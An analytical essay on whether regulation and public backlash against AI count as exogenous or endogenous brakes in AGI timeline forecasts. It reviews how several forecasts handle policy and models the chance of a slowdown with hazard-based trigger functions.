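# Regulation and backlash as responses to AI progress in forecasts of AGI

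## What it means for a brake on AI to be exogenous or endogenous

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do it. A timeline forecast is an estimate of when AGI, or some milestone on the way to it, will arrive, given as a median date or a probability distribution. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), require only roughly median human performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks, a lower standard that AI would meet sooner.

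Most of the argument over when AGI will arrive is about technical inputs such as chips, money, data and algorithms, but people can also slow the work on purpose. A brake is any law, moratorium, local restriction or company pause that slows the development of more capable AI. Genewein and colleagues discuss brakes such as licences for the largest models, compulsory safety evaluations, temporary moratoria, caps on capability, and company promises not to scale up further without enough evidence of safety. A county's refusal of planning permission for a data centre is also a brake if it delays the training of a better model.

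A rule on the use of AI, such as a ban on AI doctors, slows development only if the lost revenue would have paid for the next model. Alexander worries mainly about this kind of regulation. He thinks it could lengthen the time between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge work and AI that *does* half of it. He gives even odds that this gap will last less than ten years, and he attributes almost all of the chance of a longer one to regulation.

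### Two plain cases

Economists call a variable exogenous if its value comes from outside their model, and endogenous if the model determines it. Likewise, a brake on AI is exogenous if its probability in the forecast does not depend on how AI is progressing, and endogenous if its probability or strength depends on AI progress or its effects.

A war that cuts the supply of chips is an exogenous brake on AI, and the 2026 war in Iran threatened to do this. Semafor's *Iran war exposes risks to the AI boom* (2026) noted that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced semiconductors, and that Taiwan relies heavily on fuel shipped through the Strait of Hormuz. Helium, which chipmakers use to cool silicon wafers, takes the same route. The Straits Times' *How the Iran war could derail the AI boom* reported that Qatar accounts for about a third of the world's helium and that South Korean chipmakers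 had stocks for around six months. Taiwan looked more exposed. It bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026).

Strictly, a war is a supply shock rather than a brake, because nobody fights it to slow AI. A wartime order rationing electricity to data centres would be a brake. Both have causes outside AI, so a forecaster can give each event the same probability under fast AI progress as under slow progress.

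Suppose AI systems take over most bookkeeping and customer-service work within two years, unemployment climbs, and a parliament passes a moratorium on training larger models. The moratorium is endogenous because AI progress caused the layoffs that led to it. A forecaster would therefore be wrong to give it the same probability whether AI progress is fast or slow.

Whether a restriction is exogenous or endogenous depends on the reason for it, so two identical restrictions can fall into different categories. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Tax Changes* (Romer and Romer, 2007) applies this distinction to American tax changes since the Second World War, using presidential speeches and congressional reports to identify the reason for each. It classifies a tax rise to cool an overheating economy as endogenous, because the state of the economy prompted it, and a rise of the same size to pay down an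 old deficit as exogenous. Likewise, if a county freezes permits for every heavy user of water during a drought, the freeze may slow AI, but it is exogenous. The same freeze is endogenous if the county adopts it because residents resent AI.

Whether a war is an exogenous or endogenous brake on AI can depend on the motive for starting it. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers what China might do if its leaders believed that American laboratories were close to a breakthrough and their own were falling behind. China could then try to slow American AI, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. The blockade would affect chip supply much as any other war in the region would, but AI progress would have made it more likely. A forecaster who treats a war over Taiwan as exogenous is therefore assuming, probably without noticing, that China would not start one to slow American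 AI.

### The loop, and two loops that oppose it

The case for endogenous brakes is that AI progress sets off the responses that slow it. More capable AI does paid work, causes accidents and gives criminals new tools. The public and officials notice some of these effects, and their opinion of AI changes. This puts pressure on governments and companies, some of which respond with policies that slow development. The pace of development then determines how capable AI will be the next year.

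Leicht states this view most clearly in *Homeostatic AI Progress*. (Homeostasis is the tendency of a system to pull itself back towards a steady state, as a body does when it regulates its temperature.) He argues that the speed of change matters as well as its size. The automation of weaving came suddenly, and craftsmen rose up violently. The automation of farming also displaced workers, but slowly enough for them to move to the cities and find other jobs, and the backlash was milder. Two cases cannot prove a general law, but they show how the same amount of automation could provoke very different political reactions depending on how many years it takes. Leicht adds two frictions that don't depend on politics. A company that grows very fast becomes worse at research, and a popular model uses up computing power that could have trained its successor. Neither is a brake as defined above, but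 both get stronger as AI improves.

The loop works only if each step leads to the next, and people have long disputed whether visible effects change public opinion. Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, an essay from the time of President Biden's executive order on AI safety, criticises what he calls "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". He traces it partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who used to picture a small team building a superhuman system in a basement. In that story, people have nothing to react to until the end. Barnett also discusses Marius Hobbhahn, who had imagined a future in which people forget serious AI incidents as quickly as they forget an oil spill. Stefan Schubert replied to Hobbhahn that an oil spill is a familiar kind of accident, whereas harm from a new and poorly understood technology would make people fear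 what comes next.

Barnett's evidence is the burst of activity that followed the first impressive language models: the executive order, a British summit on AI safety, hearings in Congress, and an open letter calling for a pause. All of this happened when AI had done little harm and had little effect on the economy. This is decent evidence that capability can change opinion and policy, even before AI does much damage. It is much weaker evidence that those changes then slow development, since none of these events shows that development slowed down.

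Two other loops, dependence and competition, run the opposite way. As AI improves, more jobs, savings, public services and military systems come to rely on it, so restricting it would do more damage and fewer politicians will want to try. It also offers a larger commercial and military advantage, so each country and company has more to fear from slowing down alone. Genewein and colleagues, who are writing about progress beyond AGI, list deliberate slowdown as a possible bottleneck, with accidents, misuse and societal backlash among the causes. They also list forces that could override it, including economic and political pressure and races between countries. For this they draw on an argument by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the report, that states and firms which adopt powerful technologies tend to survive and expand, while those that refuse lose influence.

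Leicht accepts that a race could in principle outweigh the backlash, but doubts that it would. He argues that if an American president ignored mass job losses for the sake of the race, a rival candidate or a state government would take up the cause and win votes with it. He seems right that politicians would have an incentive to campaign against AI, but it is less clear whether the winner would then accept falling behind China. Since capability drives all three loops, an advance in AI strengthens both the demand for a brake and the resistance to it, and we can't tell by logic alone which grows faster.

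### Why the choice changes the forecast

Suppose that technical progress alone would bring AGI in either 2 years (the fast world) or 10 years (the slow world), with a 50% chance of each. A brake, if one comes, adds 5 years. Averaged over both worlds, the chance of a brake is 40%. What is the chance of AGI within 3 years?

It can happen only in the fast world, and only if no brake comes. If the brake is exogenous, its chance is 40% in both worlds, and the answer is 50% × 60% = 30%. Now suppose that fast progress provokes the brake, so that it strikes in 70% of fast worlds and 10% of slow ones. The average is still 40%, but the answer falls to 50% × 30% = 15%. If dependence and competition win instead, and the brake strikes in 10% of fast worlds and 70% of slow ones, the answer is 50% × 90% = 45%. The full distributions look like this:

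| Chance of a brake (fast world / slow world) | AGI in 2 years | In 7 years | In 10 years | In 15 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 40% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 8 years |
| 70% / 10% | 15% | 35% | 45% | 5% | 8 years |
| 10% / 70% | 45% | 5% | 15% | 35% | 8 years |

The average wait for AGI is the same in every case, but the spread of possible dates differs. If fast progress provokes the brake, the distribution narrows, and very early and very late dates both become less likely. If the brake occurs mainly when progress is slow, the distribution widens. So two forecasters can agree on the technology, the overall chance of a brake and the length of the delay, and still differ threefold on the chance of AGI within 3 years.

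The forecasters would also still disagree after getting new evidence about the technology. If both learned for certain that they live in the fast world, the one who expects provoked brakes would move from 15% to 30%, and the one who expects dependence and competition to outweigh them would move from 45% to 90%.

Adding the expected delay to every date gives the wrong forecast. The expected delay here is 40% of 5 years, or 2 years, so AGI would come in 4 years or in 12. The chance of AGI within 3 years would then be zero, which is wrong on all three assumptions. Leicht warns forecasters against lengthening their timelines by a fixed amount. He wants them to expect more friction the more their predicted AI would strain society.

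Comparing cases with and without a brake shows how much the brake delays AGI only if the brake is exogenous. A statistician who could observe many copies of the 70%/10% case would find that AGI takes 8 years on average both with and without a brake. The brake would appear to have no effect, even though it adds 5 years wherever it occurs, because it occurs mostly where AGI would otherwise have come early. In the 10%/70% case, the same comparison would show a gap of 10 years, twice the true effect.

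Romer and Romer describe this error for taxes. If governments raise taxes just in time to prevent a boom, output grows normally afterwards, and a statistician who ignores why taxes rose will underestimate the effect of the increase. Romer and Romer used only exogenous tax changes and found larger effects on output than broader measures had suggested. Economists had known about the problem for decades but had done little about it. *Some Implications of Endogenous Stabilization Policy* (1972) criticized studies for warning that policy might be endogenous and then treating it as exogenous anyway.

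### Whether, when and how much

The example assumed that the brake arrives in time and adds exactly 5 years. In a real forecast, these are separate questions from whether a brake comes at all, but people often treat all three as one. In a couple of sentences, for example, Klee's essay *AGI timelines ignore the social factor at their peril*, an entry in a contest on AGI forecasts, goes from a highly publicised mishap with an intermediate AI to a public backlash, and then to regulation that delays AGI by at least a few decades. On this basis Klee would cut one funder's estimate of the probability of AGI to 2%. Each step may be plausible, but evidence that mishaps lead to regulation doesn't show that the regulation would delay AGI by decades.

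A forecaster could be right that a brake is likely and still have no reason to move the date of AGI, because the brake may come too late or add too little delay. If the chance of a brake in the fast world stays at 70% but the legislature takes 3 years to pass it, AGI will already have arrived, and the chance of AGI within 3 years is 50%, the same as with no brake. If the brake instead comes at once but adds only 6 months, AGI in the fast world arrives after two and a half years at the latest, and the chance is again 50%.

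Predictions about AI policy often answer only one or two of the three questions. Barnett gives a 60–90% probability that the United States will adopt sensible rules for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. This covers whether the rules will come and, loosely, when, but not how much they would slow AI progress. Tests of this kind might delay a new model by a few weeks. Alexander expects a ban on open-source AI (models that anyone can download and run) after the first warning shot, unless cost has already put such models out of reach. By a warning shot he means a disaster or near-disaster that frightens people about AI as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 frightened them about terrorism. He ties the timing to an event, but such a ban would leave companies with closed models free to carry on.

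AI progress can also push the three answers in different directions. According to Genewein and colleagues, large, visible accidents make a deliberate slowdown more likely. But if only some countries slow down, development may move to places with weaker oversight, so the brake may become less effective even as it becomes more likely.

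## How existing AI timeline forecasts handle regulation

Few people who publish AGI forecasts estimate whether and when regulation or backlash will slow development, and by how much. Most leave policy out. Some reduce it to a single probability and multiply it by their other probabilities, and a few describe how AI progress could provoke a backlash without estimating how that would change their dates. So when two forecasters both give a median of 2034, one may mean that AGI has a 50% chance of existing by then, and the other that it would have that chance if regulation or backlash didn't slow development.

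### Forecasts that leave policy out

The older models estimate how much computing power AGI needs and when a developer will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called the biological anchors report, estimated the requirement by comparison with the human brain and with evolution, then projected hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) added a feedback loop, in which AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest. Neither model calculates a political response. A user who wanted to represent a law would have to lower the assumed spending or rate of improvement by hand.

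*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a whole economy for the research group Epoch AI. Investment buys chips and research, which together raise "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI take over more tasks, output rises, and the economy reinvests part of the gain in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest at each point to maximize consumption over time, so investment responds to AI progress. In an optional setting, the planner also revises its beliefs about how hard automation is and adjusts investment to match.

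Users of *GATE* can cap the size of training runs "to mimic regulatory constraints", or tax hardware, and see how much this delays automation. This is a useful experiment, but the user chooses the cap, and faster automation does not make it more likely or stricter.

The omission matters most for jobs. GATE offers two settings for displaced workers: they either move smoothly into tasks that AI can't yet do or leave the labour force for good. Under the second setting, the planner would keep investing even if AI put most people out of work, because its objective depends on total consumption and the model doesn't include voters. The developers say future versions may include rules that keep AI out of occupations such as law. Such rules would add one possible result of a backlash without modelling the backlash itself.

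The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has changed its view of what its forecast dates mean. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the "automated coder", a system good enough that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Kokotajlo (2026), who runs the project, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. None of the reasons they gave concerned policy.

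In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts would now assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow it. They admitted that their earlier practice had been unclear. Their supplementary material had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some of them had been assuming the opposite. Comparing their older medians with the newer ones is therefore risky, since part of any change may come from the new definition.

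The three forecasters adjust the model's output for other things it omits. Lifland allows for undiscovered mistakes and data shortages. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident, and cut it to 60%. They call the results their "all-things-considered" views, but these no longer account for regulation.

Critics of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario of rapid AI progress, imagined a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delaying AGI into the next decade. The group replied that shocks like these were part of the reason its median date was later than its single most likely date. If each had an independent 30% chance, the most likely story would include none of them, yet the chance of at least one would be 66%. But this treats public protest as a chance event, like a war or a market crash. If AI progress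 provokes the protest, it should be more likely in the futures where AGI would otherwise come soonest.

The newer wording avoids that problem, but "conditional on no slowdown" is easy to misread. Take the earlier example in which AGI is either 2 or 10 years away with equal probability, and a brake is applied in 70% of fast worlds and 10% of slow ones. If governments could bind themselves never to slow AI, the chance of AGI within 3 years would be 50%. If a forecaster instead merely learns that no brake will be applied, the chance is only 25%, because most fast worlds would have provoked one and so she is probably in a slow world. Lifland and colleagues seem to mean the 50% figure. A prediction market that refunded all bets if a government intervened would estimate the 25% figure.

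### Regulation as one factor in a product

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, do give regulation a number. They wrote the essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, and they use a demanding definition. By 2043, AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies must already have deployed it at scale. They list ten conditions for this and multiply the probabilities:

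| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.06% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
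| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

The arithmetic is right, and politics has little effect on the result. The five technical conditions alone reduce the probability to about 1%. Without regulation and AI-caused delay, the final figure would rise only from 0.40% to 0.63%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give AGI a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by regulation and the same chance of avoiding derailment by war, but they support the regulation estimate with much less evidence. For war, they collected forecasts from prediction markets, expert polls and forecasting groups. They then estimated a 40% chance of a severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline, for a 30% chance of derailment. For regulation, they listed technologies that societies have held back, including nuclear power, human cloning and, for a few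 years in America, genetic tests sold directly to consumers, and guessed that the benefits of AI would probably overcome attempts to restrict it. They did not separately estimate how likely regulation was to slow AI and how long the delay would last.

Regulation and AI-caused delay both depend on how AI is progressing, but their probabilities can still be multiplied in as long as each one assumes that the earlier conditions have come true. The two authors write that "conditional on AGI, we expect the odds of regulation to rise massively", so their 70% already describes a world in which the technology has succeeded. This is a crude form of endogenous brake, but it is defensible for the single answer they give.

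Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to change their numbers, but the regulation estimate depends on when AGI is expected. Someone who expects the technology to be ready by 2030 will raise the first five probabilities and may well leave regulation at 70%. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that AGI, if it came by 2043 at all, would probably come in the last five years of that period, when even a short delay would push it past the deadline. They advise anyone who expects AGI within 5 or 10 years to cut the risks of derailment substantially.

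This advice is good for natural pandemics, since fewer years mean fewer chances for one to strike. With a constant hazard (the same chance each year that an event begins, if it hasn't already), a 30% chance over 20 years becomes 16% over 10 years and 9% over 5. The advice is doubtful for regulation. If lawmakers react to what AI can do, or to the jobs it has destroyed, a 5-year path to AGI gives them much the same reasons to act as a 20-year path, so the chance that somebody tries to slow AI might not fall at all.

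The chance that the delay runs past 2043 does fall. A moratorium that delayed AGI from 2030 to 2033 would slow progress seriously, but it would not change whether AGI arrives by 2043. A factor of 70% estimated for one deadline therefore can't be reused for another.

The derailments may also overlap. In one form of AI-caused delay in the essay, an expensive superintelligent AGI warns people to slow down. People would presumably do so by regulating, so the same event could count twice, as AI-caused delay and as regulation. The authors also expect AGI progress to make war more likely, because rivals would fear losing their exports and military standing.

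If the three risks have separate chances of 30% for regulation, 10% for AI-caused delay and 30% for war, the chance of avoiding all of them depends on how much they overlap. It is 30% if no two ever occur together, 44% if they are independent, and 70% if they overlap as much as possible. The final estimate is then between 0.27% and 0.63%, so it remains "less than 1%" in every case.

The conclusion holds only because the technical conditions already made AGI so unlikely. If a more optimistic forecaster gave the five technical conditions a combined probability of 60% and left everything else unchanged, the same range would run from 15% to 36%. The more likely the technology seems, the more a forecast of this kind depends on the political estimates, which have the least evidence behind them.

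### Feedback without arithmetic

Genewein and colleagues list accidents and backlash among the causes of a slowdown, but give no numbers for either and leave the size of each friction as an open research question. They write about progress after AGI, so they also have no AGI date to adjust.

The forecast estimates the growth of computing power from three yearly rates. Hardware gets about 1.5 times better per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of a little over 11 times a year, which the forecast rounds down to 10, or 10 billion times over a decade. A footnote sets aside "legal and regulatory constraints that go beyond technical feasibility".

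Their figures can still give a rough idea of how restrictions would affect compute growth. If permit refusals and caps stopped hardware spending from growing but left the other two trends alone, effective compute would grow by a factor of 4.5 a year. After ten years, developers would have about one ten-thousandth of what they would otherwise have had, but still some 3 million times as much as today. The true loss would probably be larger, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. The calculation doesn't cover how likely such restrictions are or what would provoke them.

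In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates the probability of a pause but doesn't factor it into his timelines. They have a median of 2034 and, according to a footnote, assume "no international pause on AI research". Yet he gives about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the "point of no return", after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years.

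The two statements are compatible because he expects the point of no return to come some time after AGI, with even odds that the gap is under 10 years. Many of the pauses he imagines could begin after AGI arrives. But some would presumably begin earlier, and he leaves those out of his dates too.

Alexander also thinks a pause is more likely if there are more warning shots, and if timelines are long, presumably because diplomats would have more time. This effect of timelines is the opposite of the backlash Leicht expects, so it would widen the range of possible dates rather than narrow it.

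Regulation is also a large part of why he gives only a 25% chance that AGI will spread through knowledge work in less than 3 years. But he expects such restrictions to weaken with time. He notes that regulators delayed the robotaxi company Waymo by only about five years. Some jobs need no official approval, and good results there would help AI companies win the argument for allowing AI in other jobs.

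Alexander gives even odds that AI will go from AGI to outperforming the greatest human geniuses in most fields within 4 years, compared with 10 years for it to spread into ordinary jobs. So in most of the futures he expects, superhuman AI exists while regulation may still be keeping weaker systems out of many offices. How much policy matters to a forecast therefore depends heavily on its definition of AGI. Rules on use barely affect Alexander's AGI date because his definition only requires that AI be *able* to do the work, but they could determine whether AI meets Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition, which requires deployment at scale.

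### Why forecasters leave policy out

One reason some forecasts leave out regulation is a lack of data. Forecasters can fit trends to chip prices and test scores, but governments have imposed too few moratoria on frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) for anyone to estimate how often they happen. *GATE* cites "very limited empirical evidence" even for its economic and technical parameters. The lack of data justifies uncertainty about whether regulation will slow AI progress, but it doesn't justify assigning that a probability of zero, as readers do when they treat a forecast that leaves out policy as an unconditional prediction.

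Some forecasters also think the technical question is better answered on its own. Lifland and colleagues think their conditional forecast is more informative than trying to weigh various levels of slowdown. It also makes disagreements clearer, since people can debate algorithmic progress without having to agree on what Congress will do.

But forecasts of what is technically feasible are not completely separate from regulation. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extrapolates from how much AI speeds up programmers and how fast AI companies' revenue is growing. Both measures reflect any effects of existing laws and company caution, so they may understate what is technically feasible. Investors who fear a moratorium may also spend less on data centres years before one passes.

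The best reason to leave regulation out of a forecast is to make it more useful to policymakers. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* "do not account for any policy intervention from the UK government", because officials want to use the scenarios to test policies. A minister deciding whether to act needs to know what would happen if she didn't, and she can't learn that from a forecast that already includes her likely decision. Similarly, Lifland and colleagues now simulate the leading company's training runs, partly to predict the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development.

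This argument applies only to policies that the reader controls. A British minister cannot decide whether Washington will cap training runs, so she still needs a forecast of American policy. A student choosing a career, or a pension fund buying shares in chipmakers, controls none of these policies and needs a forecast that includes all those likely to slow AI progress.

Alexander's dates show how large the difference can be. The chance of AGI by a given year is the chance that the technology would be ready by then, multiplied by the chance that no pause has delayed it past that year. He gives the technology a 50% chance of being ready by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If a long pause is equally likely to delay AGI whichever year the technology would be ready, and his probability is spread evenly between those two dates, a 10% chance of a pause moves the median from 2034 to 2036, a 20% chance to 2039,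 and a 30% chance to 2043. At 40%, the median falls after 2045.

Since a brake can only delay AGI, a median forecast that accounts for policy can't be earlier than one that leaves it out. How much later it falls depends on the chance of a brake at each date. The calculation above used the same chance for every year, but if AI progress provokes the brake, that chance should vary with what AI can do at the time.

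## Trigger functions that tie a slowdown to capability

The earlier examples assumed that a brake comes in 70% of fast worlds and 10% of slow ones. A forecaster can instead derive percentages like these from a trigger function, a rule that sets the hazard or strength of a brake based on the state of AI, such as its capability, the accidents it has caused or the jobs it has taken. The simple model below is an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers.

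### The chance of a brake before AGI

Let c be the capability of the best AI, from 0 today to 10 at AGI, and let it rise by g points a year. If g = 2, AGI is 5 years away. The slowdown takes one fixed form, such as a national moratorium on larger training runs. Its hazard h(c) is the chance per year that it begins when capability is c, given that it hasn't begun yet.

Over a very short time dt, the chance that the brake begins is h(c) × dt. Adding up these amounts along the path gives the accumulated hazard, H. The chance that the brake has not begun by the end is exp(−H), so the chance that it has is 1 − exp(−H). The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same arithmetic for the risk that humans lose control of AI. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. The probability is a little lower than the sum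 because only the first occurrence counts.

AI spends 1/g years at each point of capability, so the sum over time can become a sum over capability:

P(brake before AGI) = 1 − exp(−(1/g) ∫ h(c) dc), with c running from 0 to 10.

If h(c) = 0.02 × exp(0.3c), the hazard is 2% a year today, 9% a year halfway to AGI and 40% a year just before it. The integral of h from today to AGI is 1.27. Dividing by g = 2 gives an accumulated hazard of 0.64, so the chance of a brake is 47%.

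A constant hazard of 0.127 a year gives the same 47% chance of a moratorium over the 5 years but spreads the risk evenly. With the rising hazard, 82% of the total hazard falls in the second half of the path. So if no moratorium has come by the halfway point, a forecaster should put the chance of one in the remaining two and a half years at 27% with the constant hazard and 41% with the rising one.

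### When faster progress makes a brake likelier

In this formula, doubling the speed of AI progress halves the accumulated hazard. The formula assumes that people react only to how capable AI is, so faster progress gives them less time to react at each level. At g = 5, AGI is 2 years away and the chance of a brake falls to 22%. At g = 1, AGI is 10 years away, which gives opponents more time to get a moratorium, and the chance rises to 72%.

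To let people react to speed as well, multiply the hazard by (g/2)^p, where p is the speed sensitivity. At g = 2 the multiplier is 1, so the chance of a brake stays at 47%. At other speeds it depends on p:

| Speed sensitivity | g = 1 (AGI in 10 years) | g = 2 (5 years) | g = 5 (2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 72% | 47% | 22% |
| p = 1 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| p = 2 | 27% | 47% | 80% |

Faster progress makes a brake before AGI more likely only if the yearly hazard rises more than proportionally with speed (p > 1). At p = 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years until AGI, so the chance of a brake stays the same. At p = 0.5, going from g = 2 to g = 5 raises the yearly hazard at each capability level by 58% but lowers the chance of a brake before AGI from 47% to 33%. Faster progress can therefore provoke more opposition without being more likely to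 be stopped.

The first and last columns match the slow and fast worlds of the earlier example. With the same even odds and 5-year delay, the chance of AGI within 3 years is 39% at p = 0, 26% at p = 1 and 10% at p = 2. The earlier split of 70% in fast worlds and 10% in slow ones requires a p of about 2.5. The opposite split requires a p of about −0.5, which means people would have to be *less* willing to restrict AI of a given capability when it is improving faster. Fear of losing a race could have that effect.

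*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) finds the same dividing line for catastrophes. In its model, the hazard of a civilisation-ending disaster depends on the level of technology and on its rate of change. If policy is fixed, speeding up technology lowers the total risk when the exponent on the rate of change is below 1, leaves it the same when the exponent is 1, and raises it when the exponent is above 1. The paper models disasters rather than laws, but the integral is the same.

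Their work and Gan's also suggest where different values of p could come from. Gan separates the danger of having a model in use, which grows with every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which grows with every gain in capability. A brake could have similar causes. If each month of living with AI gives its opponents another chance to win a vote, p is 0. If each new model gives them one chance, however soon it follows the last, p is 1. A mixture of the two gives a value in between, so neither cause can make a brake likelier to come before a given level of capability when AI progresses faster. That would require several changes at once to provoke people more than the same changes one after another.

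Progress may also speed up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that AI helps to develop its successors. Progress then takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and about 3 months to cover the second, where Gan places three quarters of the danger. If the 5-year path above had this shape, the first half would take 50 months and the second 10. The chance of a brake would be 31% at p = 0, 47% at p = 1 and 80% at p = 2. Acceleration makes p matter even between two forecasts with the same date for AGI. If people react only to capability, they will have little time left to stop the most alarming systems when those systems arrive.

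### Leicht's case for self-limiting progress

In *Homeostatic AI Progress* (April 2025), Leicht argues that very fast progress would slow itself down, using the *AI 2027* scenario as his main example. He doesn't give a formula, but his claim can be compared with the model. He describes three frictions.

First, a fast-growing company becomes worse at research because, Leicht argues, it fills up with people working on reliability, marketing and legal problems, and with their managers. Smaller and more inventive rivals might not take over, because the leaders hold contracts for most of the scarce chips. Leicht considers this decline in research the weakest of the three effects.

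The second is competition for chips between customers and research. Decisions made years earlier determine each year's supply of computing power, so a sudden leap in what AI can do raises demand for running it without raising supply. He thinks efficiency gains help less than they seem to, because if an AI agent can work twice as long on a task and people use it twice as often, it needs four times the computing power. He doubts that a government would fix the problem by reserving chips for research, because it would also want to run the best models throughout its armed forces.

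Even if this friction is real, it may cause little delay. In Gan's model, cutting research's share of a company's computing power from 50% to 25% lengthens an 18-month path only to 22 months. The delay is small partly because total computing power doubles every six months, and partly because Gan assumes that research speed rises only with the square root of the computing power used for research.

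Backlash is the third friction. Leicht expects people to resent AI for taking over art, personal contact and their own trades, as well as for taking jobs, and populist politicians to use that resentment. Backlash raises h, while the first two frictions lower g directly, without anyone passing a law.

Leicht considers four ways in which AI might escape these frictions:

- AI could speed up AI research. He doubts that a shortage of engineers is what holds research back, since second-tier companies have plenty of good ones and haven't made major advances. He admits that readers who expect improvements in software alone to cause an explosion in capability may not find his argument persuasive.
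- AI could remove the bottlenecks, by improving chip manufacturing or by helping governments to manage the transition. He finds this more plausible but expects it to be hard and slow.
- Companies could keep improving AI without releasing it, so that the public has less to react to. He replies that investors will want proof that it works in the real world before they commit sums comparable to a large share of a country's GDP.
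- AI could reach people directly, as image generators did when they bypassed graphic designers. He thinks this works only when little is at stake, because people want institutions they trust to stand behind decisions about money or health.

Direct adoption would avoid the friction of slow institutions, but it may not avoid political backlash and could add to it. A designer who loses her clients to an app within a year has more reason to be angry than one whose employer brings the software in slowly.

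Leicht needs p to be above 1 for faster progress to make a brake more likely. In the model, this means the yearly hazard at each level of capability must be more than 2.5 times as high when progress is 5 points a year as when it is 2. His comparison of weaving with farming suggests that faster automation provokes a stronger reaction, but this would also be true at p = 0.5.

He ends with Amontons' First Law, that friction is proportional to load, but this doesn't settle it either. If the load is the speed of progress, then p = 1, and speed makes no difference to the chance of a brake before AGI. He gets closer to what he needs when he writes that people put up with gradual change only until it reaches a certain pace. If opposition is weak below that pace and strong above it, p could be well above 1 near that pace, but he doesn't say what the pace is.

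He could also use a lower p if faster progress led to longer brakes. At p = 0, the chance of a brake falls from 47% to 22% when g rises from 2 to 5, so the expected delay would stay the same if the brake lasted a little more than twice as long.

### Other shapes of trigger

The table compares the rising hazard above with three other possible shapes at g = 2 and p = 0, each scaled to give the same 47% chance of a brake before AGI.

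| Trigger | Hazard per year | Brake by c = 5 (2.5 years) | By c = 8 (4 years) | By AGI (5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.13 throughout | 27% | 40% | 47% |
| Exponential | from 0.02 to 0.40 | 11% | 28% | 47% |
| S-curve | near 0, then levels off just above 0.3 | 5% | 29% | 47% |
| Threshold at c = 8 | 0, then 0.64 | 0% | 0% | 47% |

At g = 5, all four give 22%, because only the total area under the hazard curve matters. The shape determines *when* a brake is likely to come. (A rule that was certain to stop development at a set capability would be an exception, since it would take effect at any speed.)

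An S-curve makes sense if a policy spreads by imitation. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) uses logistic growth, the standard S-curve, to forecast when a policy that is spreading among American states will become national law. A separate model predicts how many states must adopt it first. Among policies on which the federal government did act, the forecasts came close to the true year for several well-known ones. Such a curve also follows the pace of politics, so if states copy each other at the same rate however fast AI improves, faster progress leaves fewer years for the policy to spread.

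If each incident has the same small chance of setting off a brake, the hazard is the number of incidents a year times that chance, and the earlier formula still applies. The result changes if people react to several incidents close together. Suppose AI causes one serious incident for each point of capability, so that there are ten on the way to AGI at any speed. The chance that an incident is followed by another within a month is 15% at g = 2 and 34% at g = 5. If passing a law takes two incidents within a month, the hazard rises almost with the square of speed, and p is close to 2. This is one way to get the high value that Leicht needs.

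Public attention could also cluster if one controversy leads to more. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models this for AI used in public services. In each period, the intensity of controversy depends on a fixed baseline and a fading memory of past controversies and past trust. Each person's trust depends on other people's trust, their own initial attitude and how much controversy they perceive. After a scandal, the system either settles down or keeps moving further from where it began.

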